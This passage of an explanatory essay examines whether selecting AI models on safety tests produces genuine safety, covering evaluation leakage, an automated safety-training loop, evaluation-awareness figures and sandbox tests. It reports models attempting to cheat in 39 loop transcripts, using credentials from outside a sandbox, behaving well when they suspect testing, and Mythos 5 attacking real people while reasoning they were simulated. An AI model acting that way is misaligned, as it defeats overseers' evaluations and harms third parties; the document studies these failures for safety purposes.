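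The separation isn't complete. A technical error let the programs that assign rewards read Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes, which could have influenced what the model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic still judged the risk that the model had overfitted to its alignment evaluations to be low. A few months later, the company had a Claude model review its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the reviewer noted that a mechanism for keeping data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

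Even without errors, the audits influence development. When an audit reveals a problem, the team fixes it and then tests the fixed model in a later audit. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring and audits inform training indirectly. Like other held-out sets, they become less reliable with reuse, though much more slowly than a test used in every round of a loop.

### A loop that selects on safety benchmarks

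Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a loop guided mainly by safety tests. Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and privacy violations, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model, tested it on public benchmarks, and tried again. The score was how far the new model had moved from the original model's result toward a perfect one, as a share of the total distance.

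Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the type of failure. On deception, it closed 82 percent in one run of more than 150 attempts and 85 percent on average over several runs. Proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent on average, but the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which may explain much of the difference.

The best methods also improved results on safety benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the search, and on Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that selecting on safety tests can improve behaviour beyond those tests. It is weaker evidence about real use, because the unseen benchmarks and Petri are also tests, and a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested would do better on all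 of them. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap, while the released model closed 72 percent. Safety tests could therefore soon guide a large part of a production model's training. The loop needed supervision. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before it ran, and a later review of about 1,600 transcripts found attempts to cheat in 39 of them.

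### Models that recognise the test

A safety test can also miss unsafe behaviour because the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a test would normally catch 80 percent of unsafe versions, but half of those detect the test and behave well. The test then catches only 40 percent, and the chance that a version that passes is unsafe rises from 18 to 40 percent.

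Anthropic had an investigator examine each audit transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, using tools for reading the model's internal state. A judge then scored how far a sense of being tested had shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was linked to a specific choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

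*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39 percent could therefore be good behaviour that appears only in tests.

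UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a much higher figure for a pre-release version of the model, which in 96 percent of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations can be elaborate. In an earlier one, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research.

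The 96 percent and the 43 percent measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. But the higher figure does show that these evaluations provide very little evidence about how the model behaves when the possibility of a test doesn't occur to it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

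Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating stayed at low for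 Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with it.

None of these findings shows that selecting on safety tests made the models more aware of being tested. More capable models may simply be better at noticing signs of a test, and may have read more about such tests in training.

Selection could have this effect in principle, even without any training on the test. In the example with 50 unsafe candidates, suppose that 10 recognise the test and behave well, and the other 40 don't recognise it and fail. Only a fifth of the unsafe candidates could recognise the test, but all of the unsafe candidates that pass can. The chance that a passing candidate is unsafe is still 18 percent, but a second test that the same candidates can recognise would catch none of them.

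A developer could test whether this happens by keeping the versions that its safety tests reject and comparing them with the accepted ones, using a measure of awareness that wasn't used to choose between them. The figures for Mythos 5.2 come from versions of a single model, so they can't be used for that comparison.
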